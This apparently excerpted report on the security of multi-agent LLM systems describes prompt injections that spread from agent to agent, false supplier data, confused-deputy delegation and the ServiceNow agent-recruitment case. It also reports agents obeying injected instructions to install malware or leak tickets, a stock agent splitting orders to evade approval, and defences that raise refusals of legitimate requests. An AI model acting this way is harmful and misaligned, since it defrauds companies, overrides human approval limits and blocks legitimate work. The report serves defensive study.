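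False information can also mislead agents without any hidden instruction. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested agents in a version of the Beer Game where an importer depends on a port. A first warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days, and an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. A closure would reduce the importer's supply by about 12 units, so a proportionate response to the first warning is to order about six extra.

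The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a benchmark chain that stocked up in proportion to the risk. Most also stocked up at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port doesn't supply directly. On average, the warning raised costs for every chain run by language models but lowered them for the best conventional ordering rule. The increase was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't measurably lower costs for any of the chains run by language models.

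These warnings were made in good faith, but an invented one could have the same effect. It might come from a supplier who wants to sell more, or from someone who has broken into a supplier's email account. A filter for injected instructions would find none, because the message contains only a claim about the weather. The purchasing agent might confirm that the message comes from a known supplier and that the new order stays within its limit, and still buy far too much.

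An attacker could also withhold a true message. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) simulates a factory that assembles monitors and can't buy chips for four periods. With two periods' notice, a planning program delivered all 40 monitors on time and earned 1,766 in the simulation's currency. Without notice, it delivered 24 and earned 919. Deleting one email could cost this factory almost half its profit. The experiment used conventional planning programs instead of language models, but any purchasing agent would have the same problem because it can't check a message it never receives.

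The purchasing agent could also disclose the company's plans. It reads the production schedule, and a supplier has good reasons to ask when parts are needed and in what quantity. Each answer may look harmless, but together they could reveal a product's launch date or how urgently the company needs a part, which helps the supplier raise its price. The questions may come from the supplier's agent, which the company can't control.

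Dividing the work among several agents can also weaken the effect of a false message. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested attacks that sent fabricated information to financial trading agents, and these succeeded 75% of the time against a single agent.

The rate in *Fake News, Real Crashes* fell to 28% when agents worked in a line and to 9% in a star-shaped hierarchy. But when the agents debated as equals, they reached an apparent consensus around the false story. These figures come from decisions about eight shares, so they can't be applied to purchasing, but they suggest that extra agents help if they check each other's information. In the production system, only the purchasing agent reads the supplier's quotation, so the other agents have nothing to check it against.

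### Agents with conflicting targets

An agent can meet its own target and still harm the plant. In another hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a stock agent tries to keep products available while a cash agent tries to minimise the money tied up in inventory. After a product sells out, the stock agent increases its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

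The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses. A check on either agent's performance would find nothing wrong, because both are meeting their targets.

This conflict can arise without an attacker, but someone could also start it deliberately or exploit it. A supplier that earns more from small orders could delay one delivery to cause the first shortage. A fraudster would benefit even more from the final stage, when the company routinely places orders for $9,999, because a fake order for that amount would look normal and need no approval.

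Purchasing and production can also compete for the same money. In Wodecki and colleagues' simulator, a purchase goes through only if the factory's cash and credit, minus existing commitments, cover its cost. A supplier could therefore stop production by offering a generous discount on a large quantity of one component. The offer would pass the purchasing agent's price check, but the purchase could use up the credit that the factory needs for a different part.

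### From office software to machine control

Engineers often describe a factory's systems with the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks, including ERP systems, at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, places most uses of language models at levels 4 and 5. Lower levels typically use narrower predictive models. According to the guidance, language models are almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

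To protect the machines, CISA recommends sending data out of the plant's network to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the network. This closes an attacker's direct route, but the finished production plan still has to reach the plant, so an attacker could affect a machine without connecting to it. Suppose false orders fill the schedule and the planning agent postpones a machine's maintenance to make room. An employee loads the schedule as usual, and the machine runs past its service date.

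An attack could affect production more directly in Köhle and colleagues' prototype, because the agents operate the machines. In the peer arrangement, a message from one agent enters another agent's input in the same role as a user's request, with the sender's name in front. An attacker who controlled one agent, or could send messages in its name, might get other agents to stop the line or move the wrong plate, because the messages would look like valid requests from a known agent. The researchers tested whether the agents could run the factory but did not test attacks, so the likelihood of success is unknown.

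The prototype includes a policy check outside the model. Ordinary program code offers each agent only the actions that are physically possible at that moment, so an agent can't inspect a plate before loading it. However, a physically possible action can still be harmful, such as sending a good product to the recycling station. The code also relies on the summary of the factory's state, so false information in that summary could make it allow the wrong actions or block the right ones.

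False data passed between agents is unlikely to lead to injuries in a factory that assembles wooden blocks. On a machine with adjustable temperature or pressure, it could result in an unsafe setting. The setting might be acceptable for one material but dangerous for another, in which case a simple range check would not catch it.

### Failure modes that an attacker could trigger

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report identifies six failure modes of multi-agent systems within a single organisation. It excludes adversarial scenarios, so the last column of the table is mostly inferred from the mechanisms the report describes. The main exception is monoculture collapse, for which the report gives an example of fraudsters exploiting a weakness that five agents share.

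| Failure mode | Example in production | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent misreads a forecast and the others act on it | A chart that models tend to misread |
| Communication failures | "Available" means "at the supplier" to one agent and "in our warehouse" to another | A message that relies on an ambiguous term |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same model all accept a false quotation | A document tested in advance against that model |
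| Conformity bias | Agents discussing a forecast reinforce the first confident answer | A confident false claim given to the first agent |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent stocks up for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge | A fake trend that both agents react to separately |
| Mixed motive dynamics | The stock and cash agents undermine each other | An artificial shortage |

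Cascading failures and conformity bias can look alike from outside because both end with several agents accepting the same error. In a cascade, each agent takes the previous result as given. With conformity bias, the agents become more certain as they discuss and agree. Monoculture collapse is a form of correlated failure that doesn't require the agents to communicate.

A cascade is probably the easiest failure to trigger on purpose, because the attacker needs to control only one input that the first agent trusts. Exploiting a deficient theory of mind is harder, because the attacker would have to know which agents react to the same news and what each fails to tell the others.

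Deliberate failures are likely to look different from accidental ones. Confusing 10,500 with 105,000 is such a large error that managers eventually notice it. An attacker would more likely choose an error of 20%, which managers could mistake for a good month. Reid and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate in real use by multiplying the rate in simulation by a safety factor. This is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who finds a document that causes a failure can submit it repeatedly, so a failure that was rare in testing could become frequent.

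### Differences from expense fraud

The Gradient Institute's examples are hypothetical, and the experiments with ordering and machine-control agents took place in simulations. They were not designed to collect incidents, so they cannot show whether a real production system with several agents has been attacked.

Harm from false production data tends to appear later than harm from a false expense claim. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, goods arrive four days after an agent orders them, and real materials can take months. By the time surplus goods reach the warehouse, the agents may have made several more plans based on the same false figure. Correcting it then changes future orders but doesn't cancel those already shipped.

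The effects can also be physical. A company can sometimes recover a wrongful payment from an employee's next salary, but it can't restore steel sheets that were cut for a false order. If the order damages a machine, production may also stop for other customers.

Finally, a person often has no single transaction to approve. The £1,900 hotel claim has one amount, one claimant and one payment, whereas the 354 extra units in the worked example are spread across a forecast, a schedule, purchase orders and transport bookings. A manager who reviews a purchase order will find that it matches the schedule, which matches the forecast. To find the error, the manager would have to trace the forecast back to the customers' actual orders, which is much more work than comparing a claim with a receipt.

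## Malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent

An injected instruction can affect how an agent writes its own messages. If it makes the agent copy the instruction into its next message or file, another agent receives it from inside the company. A false demand figure can mislead every agent that uses it, but it doesn't affect how those agents write their messages.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced the idea of prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent within a system. They tested it on a line of agents in which the first reads an outside document and the others, such as a summariser and an editor, refine its output. Some injected texts contained an instruction for each agent to pass on the whole text, while others contained only a command for the first agent to relay. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the relayed command rarely got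 past the second agent. The self-copying text could still get through the whole line, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history.

### How an instruction reaches agents that never saw the document

Suppose an expense system's claim record has a notes field, and an employee submits a receipt containing a hidden instruction. The intake agent treats the instruction as part of its task and copies it into the notes. The policy agent reads the notes but has not seen the receipt, so the text looks like a comment from the intake agent. If the policy agent complies, it might repeat the text in its reason for passing the claim, which the approval agent then reads. The instruction has now passed through two handoffs. It would have stopped spreading if either the intake agent or the policy agent had ignored it, or had followed it without writing it down.

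Each handoff also hides where the text came from. Lee and Tiwari tried labelling every message with the name of the agent that wrote it, but this alone cut the attacks' success rate by only 5%, since a model can follow injected text even when the source is labelled. Combining the labels with a special symbol that marks text from other agents blocked every attack. However, the researchers wrote those attacks by hand, and an automated search might find more effective ones.

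The success of malicious instructions also depends on the channel that carries them. *LivePI* (2026), which tested single agents, reports that instructions planted in a group chat worked on all five models, while those sent by email succeeded in only 2% to 20% of cases. Agents that coordinate through a company chat may therefore be easier to mislead than agents that read the same text in an email.

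Files can carry an instruction between agents that never exchange messages. In *CARI* (2026), a compromised coding agent wrote the instruction into a file for testing software. A new agent with no record of the earlier work used the file, followed the instruction and created another file containing it. The chain completed all five planned steps with each of three models. The experiment shows that instructions can spread this way, but not how often this would happen.

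In some designs, a malicious instruction can pass between agents without a file. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a model chose the actions of two robots in a single call. An instruction in the first robot's observations also misdirected the second robot in all five runs, although the second robot's observations were clean. A company that ran its policy and approval agents in one call to save money would have the same weakness.

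A malicious instruction in shared memory can take effect only if it stays there until another agent retrieves it for a task. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) separately measures whether entries stay in memory and whether agents use them, because an entry that no agent retrieves does no harm.

Lee and Tiwari's second experiment shows how much the spread of injected text depends on memory retrieval. In a simulated town, agents met in random pairs and recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o rated the injected text at 1.94 out of 10 for importance, and the text died out after three turns. When the text also manipulated the rating, GPT-4o gave it a 10, and it reached every agent in a town of ten within about five turns. Each agent had a private memory, but a shared store that ranked entries this way would be open to the same manipulation.

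Malicious instructions may get into agents' shared memory even if it stores only successful work. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), the shared memory holds complete records of tasks that the team finished successfully, so an agent could plant instructions during one of those tasks. Similarly, an expense system that kept correctly paid claims as examples would keep any instructions hidden in them.

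Companies may also share memory between agents without realising it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that separate attempts at a coding test could overwrite each other's files in a shared workspace. Any file that several agents can edit could carry an instruction from one session to another.

### Why summaries remove some instructions and keep others

A summary may leave out an injected instruction because it looks irrelevant. If the intake agent's job is to record a hotel bill's date and total, it has little reason to mention a sentence about how to treat the claim.

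However, malicious instructions can resemble the information a summary is supposed to keep. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt that OpenAI's coding tool Codex uses when one model summarises its work for another. The prompt lists key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps as things to include. The summarising model could easily mistake an injected rule about a supplier for a constraint.

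The summary can give the instruction more authority. In the systems that *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) tested, a summary replaces the earlier conversation as a single message in the user's role. Any text the summary includes from a supplier's document then has the same role as the user's requests.

It is hard to predict what an agent's summaries will keep. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) repeatedly gave a coding agent the same harmless facts and checked whether its summaries included them. The first three summaries left them out, 53 of the next 63 included them, and the 72 after that all left them out. A company that planted a test instruction and didn't find it in a few summaries could easily conclude, wrongly, that summaries never pass such instructions on.

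Filtering the summary may be too late. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, using hostile language instead of instructions. One agent replied either rudely or constructively in a discussion, and later agents read a running summary. Summaries of the hostile discussions could pass a standard toxicity detector, yet agents that read them still wrote more hostile replies than agents that read summaries of the constructive ones. Cleaning the text before summarising it greatly reduced this effect, but cleaning only the summary could leave it in place. If injected instructions behave in the same way, it would be better to check a receipt before the intake agent summarises it, while the suspicious wording is still there.

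A summary may also contain a rule that no attacker planted. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes an agent that summarised a rejection as a requirement for approval, though the records contained no such requirement. The effect did not reappear in a planned test on new examples, so it may depend on particular wording. Without the records, the next agent could not tell such a rule from a real one.

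### The simulated laboratory in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how a malicious instruction spreads between agents and how much defences against it reduce their ability to collaborate. The study simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager called Atlas, which assigns the work, and an engineer called Deng, which handles the laboratory's robot. Their task is to find conditions that produce better crystals of certain porous materials. Each agent takes messages from a queue, reasons about them, then messages other agents or runs code.

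Once the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of them an instruction to cause an explosion. They chose this agent at random, excluding Atlas because of its authority and Deng because it would probably have obeyed immediately without spreading the instruction. They ran each of 12 versions of the instruction three times, giving 36 runs for every combination of model and defence. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini. A run ended when an agent triggered the explosion, the agents stopped sending messages, or they reached a message limit.

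The main measure was robustness, the share of runs without an explosion. GPT-4o checked the agents' code for the dangerous reaction. It also rated each agent's behaviour from −2, for resisting the instruction and getting others to resist, to 2, for following it and getting others to comply. These ratings can reveal an instruction that spreads widely without any agent triggering the explosion. Agents mostly passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter that looked for exact copies would have missed much of the spread.

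The researchers tested four defences, none of which mentioned an explosion. Two added safety instructions to every agent's standing prompt. The passive version asked agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also asked them to act against the spread of such messages. The other two, which the researchers called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of safely handling a malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address. The agent refused the request in the passive vaccine, and also warned the other agents in the active one.

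A second experiment measured the agents' willingness to cooperate. The researchers gave 30 agents with ordinary message histories six unusual but harmless instructions each and counted how often the agents complied. The table shows averages across the models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
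| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Without a defence, 42 of the 180 runs ended in an explosion. Active instructions reduced this to 22 and active vaccines to 18, a difference too small to show which protects better. The two defences differed much more in their effect on cooperation. The "tax" in the title comes almost entirely from the written instructions, since the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation on average.

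Results also varied widely between models. With either set of instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions, but it followed only 26.1% of harmless requests with the passive instructions and 16.7% with the active ones, down from 91.7% without instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had more explosions with the instructions than without them. GPT-4o mini was the most vulnerable model, with a robustness of 50%. Passive vaccines did not change this, but active vaccines raised it to 86.1%. Each of these robustness figures comes from only 36 runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A company would still do well to test a defence on the model it plans to use.

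In the expense system, a similar loss of cooperation could weaken human review, even if the agents resist attacks better. Suppose 300 of the system's 6,000 daily claims include an unusual but legitimate request, and each refusal goes to a person. At the average rates in the table, passive instructions would raise refusals from 39 to 143 a day, too many for one reviewer to check properly.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd requests is only a rough proxy for cooperation, because a team of agents might refuse them and still do its normal work well. They also tested only one laboratory and one malicious goal, with fairly simple attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also uses the term "multi-agent security tax", but more broadly, for the general trade-off between stricter controls and the agents' performance.

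### Whether spread has become rarer

Researchers have not repeated the same test on successive generations of models, so there is no reliable evidence of a trend. The experiments from 2026 suggest that the spread of malicious instructions between agents has become rarer with some of the best models but remains common with others.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite self-spreading texts over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. In one test, an affected agent exchanged messages with a new agent. The system then cleared both agents' conversations, so the text could survive only in files. Texts developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 persuaded agents to take actions such as deleting a user's files, and also spread on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude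 Haiku 4.5.

A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread of malicious instructions, even when the researchers developed new texts to overcome it. This result is more encouraging than those for safety instructions in the simulated laboratory. But the laboratory instructions also had drawbacks, so a company should check how agents with such a warning treat unusual but legitimate requests.

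Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that agents with work to do spread the text less, often because the task diverted an affected agent from passing it on. That is good news for business workflows, where agents rarely sit idle. Attempts to spread the text succeeded 55% of the time when an agent stored it in a file that the system loaded into the agent's standing instructions, but only 17% of the time when it was in another file.

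*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested personal assistants that had no direct contact but read documents their users exchanged. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a planted document affected at least one assistant in 80% of runs, and the chain reached a fourth step in 24%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 100% and 76%.

These results depend on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the full text of the malicious instructions whenever an assistant sent it a document. Blocking unknown internet addresses would prevent this. In a test without the service on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the instructions affected a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. Most of this decline occurred because assistants left the instructions out of the documents they wrote, rather than because they reworded them.

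The same experiment suggests that better models make attacks more expensive but not impossible. Finding a text that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs, compared with 109 for the easiest of the four models. The researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, although the search against Luna had not been going much better at a similar stage.

Newer models aren't always safer, even within one company's range. In *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested single agents, attacks through stored memory worked about 40% of the time on GPT-5.5 and about 23% on GPT-5.2. Differences between companies can be larger. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which also tested single agents, found that indirect injections succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.2% against GPT-5.2.

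In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the choice of model hardly matters. They built a fixed workflow of ten agents and ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Depending on the model, 61% to 72% of the instructions injected through retrieved content passed through at least two handoffs unnoticed. They typically passed through four to six, and the workflow recovered from fewer than 10% of the successful injections.

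The researchers conclude that success depends only on the architecture, but their formula leaves out the model. Three models with similar results can't show that all models would behave alike, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in *Mind Viruses*, which suggests they wouldn't. The researchers' advice to check content at every handoff is still sensible, because a company can't be sure its model will resist the next attack.

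There is little evidence that malicious instructions have spread successfully between agents outside experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, none very successful. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its models against attacks, but that they had no effects outside simulated tools.

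### Network shape and a simple model of spread

Suppose each affected agent writes to k others that have not yet seen the instruction, and the instruction works on each of them with probability p. On average, one affected agent then affects kp more. After n rounds, the expected number of newly affected agents is

(kp)ⁿ

which grows if kp is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With p = 0.4, three links give kp = 1.2 and two give 0.8. After five rounds, the expected number of new cases is about 2.5 with three links and 0.3 with two. One additional link per agent can therefore decide whether the spread tends to grow or die out.

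These are averages, and chance matters a lot when only one agent is affected at the start. With three links and p = 0.4, the instruction has a 22% chance (0.6³) of failing on all three recipients and stopping immediately. The chance that it dies out sooner or later is about 56%, even though kp is above 1. An attacker who can plant the instruction repeatedly has a better chance that at least one attempt will keep spreading.

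Experiments on network shape broadly support the model. In *Mind Viruses*, six agents worked on a software project, and one of them was affected from the start. The instruction spread much less when this agent could contact only one other agent than when it could contact all five. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which tracked false claims instead of instructions, estimated that each affected agent went on to affect an average of 0.86 others in a ring and 1.21 in a network where a few agents had many links.

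An average can also hide how unevenly assistants spread the text. In larger simulations for *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with 30 assistants each, those affected early passed the text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. But 53% of all affected assistants passed it to none, while the 20% that passed it on most caused 69% of the spread. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. The spread also slowed as fewer unaffected assistants remained, an effect the simple model leaves out.

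A short, fixed workflow departs from the model even further. In a line of four agents, each agent writes to only one other, so kp can't exceed 1 and the instruction can't spread exponentially. An attack can still succeed, because the attacker needs to affect only one agent if that agent can approve a payment. The chance of reaching that agent matters more than the number of agents affected, and it depends on the route.

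### One poisoned receipt and one supplier notice

Suppose the intake agent has already accepted the instruction from the receipt, and the instruction has a 40% chance of succeeding at each later handoff. If the approval agent reads only what the policy agent writes, the instruction has to succeed twice, so the probability that the approval agent accepts it is 0.4², or 16%, assuming the two agents react independently. If they tend to fail on the same instructions, the probability could approach 40%.

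In the expense system, however, the approval agent also reads the claim record directly. The instruction can therefore reach it straight from the intake agent's notes or through the policy agent's reason. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one route succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.16) = 0.496

or about 50%. The shared record has roughly tripled the risk without adding an agent. Removing the notes field would help, because the instruction would then have to fit into something like the merchant's name.

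The payment agent's input has almost no room for an instruction, but an instruction that gets the approval agent to approve the claim is enough, because the payment agent then pays as usual. The text may also remain in the claim record, which the approval agent reads again when the employee submits another claim.

A supplier notice containing a malicious instruction enters the production system through the purchasing agent. The instruction could pass to the logistics agent in a comment on a purchase order, then to the sales agent in a note about delivery dates, and on to the demand and planning agents. The planning agent sends its schedule to three other agents (k = 3), so with p = 0.4 its kp is 1.2. Every other agent writes to only one, so its kp is 0.4.

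The instruction can return to the planning agent by routes of three, four and five handoffs. On average, it therefore returns

p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

times for each time it leaves. This is only about 0.1 when p is 0.4, and exceeds 1 only when p is above roughly 0.75. The instruction would probably fade out, especially since most of these handoffs consist of quantities and dates. It could still do damage on the way, for example by persuading the logistics agent to cancel a delivery.

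Deleting the supplier's notice wouldn't remove the copies in purchase orders and delivery notes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports one run in which a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps, and clearing an assistant's memory didn't stop it from reading another affected document. The company would have to find every record that agents wrote after reading the notice, including those where they reworded the instruction.

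## Requests to agents with greater permissions

Agents that read untrusted documents may have few permissions, so an attacker who influences one gains little at first. The attacker gains more when that agent asks one with greater permissions to act, and the second agent treats the request as routine.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the output file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so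 the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

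A payment agent is in a similar position, because it uses the company's authority to pay but acts on information from an employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the problem is harder with agents. The malicious request arrives as text inside a document or email, the model's decision is probabilistic, and the authority is spread over several agents and services.

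The confused deputy problem is hard to define precisely. A payment is a misuse of an agent's authority only if it breaks the conditions under which the company gave the agent that authority, for example that a manager has agreed to the expense. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) uses a broader definition, which counts a program as a confused deputy if a request causes it to use a permission that the requester lacks. This definition would include every honest expense payment, because companies set up payment agents to make payments from the company's account that employees can't make themselves.

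*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a user without access to the personnel database who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent should use the user's permissions instead of its own, so the request fails. A payment agent can't follow this rule, because the users who request payments don't have permission to issue them and every request would fail.

### One request through four agents

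Suppose a company pays cash advances for business trips if the employee's manager has agreed. Its payment agent may pay up to €5,000 at a time. An employee requests an advance of €4,800 and attaches a document that falsely mentions the manager's agreement. The request could pass through the expense system as follows:

1. The intake agent reads the document and enters "manager agreed" in the claim record.
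2. The policy agent finds that advances require a manager's agreement, sees the entry and marks the claim as a pass.
3. The approval agent sees the pass and approves the claim.
4. The payment agent sees the approval and pays €4,800.

Every agent stayed within its permissions, and the accounts system received a valid payment order from an authorised agent. Nobody asked the manager.

In a worked example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One message contains text that requests a payment. The first agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only limit, and the finance agent makes the payment with its own valid credentials. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't detect that the user asked only for a summary.

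The two cases need different defences. If the read-only limit had carried over to the finance agent with the task, and ordinary code had enforced it, the payment from the inbox would have failed. The same limit would not stop the false advance, because the expense system's task includes paying advances. To stop it, a person or a program has to check with the manager.

Language models are unlikely to make up for missing limits. According to Reid and colleagues, developers generally don't train models to question the authority of users who give them instructions. The models therefore tend to accept requests from other agents too.

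### The arithmetic of permissions

Suppose the intake agent is allowed to read receipts and fill in claim records, while the payment agent is allowed to read approved claims and make payments of up to €5,000 each. If the payment agent carries out every request from the intake agent, anyone who controls the intake agent has the permissions of both. An attacker with a forged receipt can then trigger these payments, and 20 requests could move €100,000.

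In a longer chain, the union covers every agent that a request can reach, which can undo the benefit of separate permissions.

Safe delegation allows only what the requester, the receiver and the task all permit. The intake agent and the payment agent have no permissions in common, so this rule rightly prevents the intake agent from causing any payment. But the approval agent can't pay either, so the rule would block its requests as well. The company therefore has to treat authorising a payment as a separate permission from making one. The payment agent can then pay no more than the smallest of three amounts: what the requester may authorise, what the payment agent may pay, and what the claim is for.

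In the table, the approval agent may authorise up to €2,000 and the intake agent may authorise nothing.

| Request | Requester's limit | Payment agent's limit | Amount of the claim | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent asks for €1,200 | €0 | €5,000 | €1,200 | €0 |
| Approval agent asks for €1,200 | €2,000 | €5,000 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Approval agent asks for €4,800 on a €1,200 claim | €2,000 | €5,000 | €1,200 | €1,200, so the request fails |
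| Approval agent asks for €2,400 | €2,000 | €5,000 | €2,400 | €2,000, so a person decides |

The same calculation works for an ordering agent, with suppliers and quantities as additional limits. It also has to cover more than money. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between agents and their tools and checks every action against a written grant. The grant specifies which agent holds it, for what purpose, which kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more times agents may delegate it. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one, and cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

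In one test, two small open models received malicious instructions in 45 situations. One proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and the other in 44, and the program blocked every attempt. This result mainly confirms that the program works as designed, since each attack required something the grant excluded.

A second test with one of the models is more informative, because the agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. The program reduced data leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9. All nine occurred in code review, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read, and the agent could include a secret in that comment.

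Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check can prevent such leaks if it looks only at who is acting, for what purpose and where the data is going, because it must treat a harmless comment and a secret one alike. By the same reasoning, a payment check that looks only at the requester, the amount and the recipient can't distinguish an honest €1,200 claim from a forged one.

The protection also depends on someone writing the grants narrowly enough. When the researchers added one external destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. A company could make a similar mistake by letting the intake agent authorise small payments when the approval agent is busy.

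Developers usually have to add such limits themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found none in the default versions of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents. They tested LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

The researchers also simulated a company with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised agent with a shared credential could perform all of them, while an agent with a narrowed credential could perform 1.5 on average. The first figure follows from the assumption that the shared credential covers everything. Both researchers also work for a company that sells access controls for agents. Still, the simulation shows why narrowing credentials matters more as a company grows, since a shared credential gives access to every system the company adds, while the reach of a narrowed one depends only on the task.

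### Cooperating agents in ServiceNow

It can be hard to decide who the requester is, as a test of a shipped product shows. ServiceNow sells software for handling internal requests such as IT problems, and its Now Assist agents can find and call each other. The security company AppOmni tested these agents with a user account that could create tickets but not read other people's. The user wrote a ticket with a hidden purpose, and an administrator later had an agent categorise it.

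The text in the ticket led this agent to recruit a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give the attacker an administrator role and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

By default, the agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the task, here the administrator. If the administrator counts as the requester, the system should allow the copying, because an administrator may read and change both tickets, but if the requester is the person who wrote the ticket, the system should refuse. It is clearer to judge the copying by the task. Categorising one ticket never requires reading another, so the system should refuse.

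Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking both who delegated the authority for an action and where the text that prompted it came from. The ServiceNow agents had valid authority from the administrator, but the text that prompted them to use it came from someone else.

A single agent with both sets of tools could have made the same mistake, so the injection itself is not specific to multi-agent systems. However, an administrator who reviewed the categorising agent's tools would have had no reason to worry about confidential tickets, because the danger came from another agent that it could call.

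ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. AppOmni's head of research agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was expected behaviour under certain default options, not a bug. By default, agents that a company publishes to the same channel join the same team and can find each other.

ServiceNow's answer is fair in that customers can separate the agents or require a person to confirm powerful actions. But many administrators don't notice the default, so it will stay in place at many companies. AppOmni (2025) has an interest in making such attacks sound alarming because in November 2025 it launched a product to detect them, but ServiceNow's reply confirms that the agents behave as AppOmni describes. AppOmni describes only its own tests and reports no attack on a customer.

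### Whether models obey other agents more readily

An agent might refuse a harmful request from a person but accept it from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 models, the newest from July 2025. They tried to make agents with command-line access install malware. The malicious command came directly from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

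The researchers tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, every model was vulnerable to the attack through another agent. The last column of the table instead gives the approximate share of model and prompt combinations that worked, based on the researchers' detailed results.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations |
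|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 74% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 81% |

The difference between how often models comply with users and with other agents is smaller than the headline result suggests, and it comes mainly from models that refused most prompts from users and documents. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six prompts when they came from a user, one when they came from a document and five when they came from another agent. Llama 4 refused every prompt from users and documents but accepted four from another agent. GPT-4o accepted four from a user and four from another agent.

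Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the wording of the request changed along with the sender. The prompts from users and documents surrounded the command with odd spelling or aggressive orders, which could make a model suspicious, whereas the first agent passed on only the bare command. The second agent also had standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to send the same bare command from a person as well.

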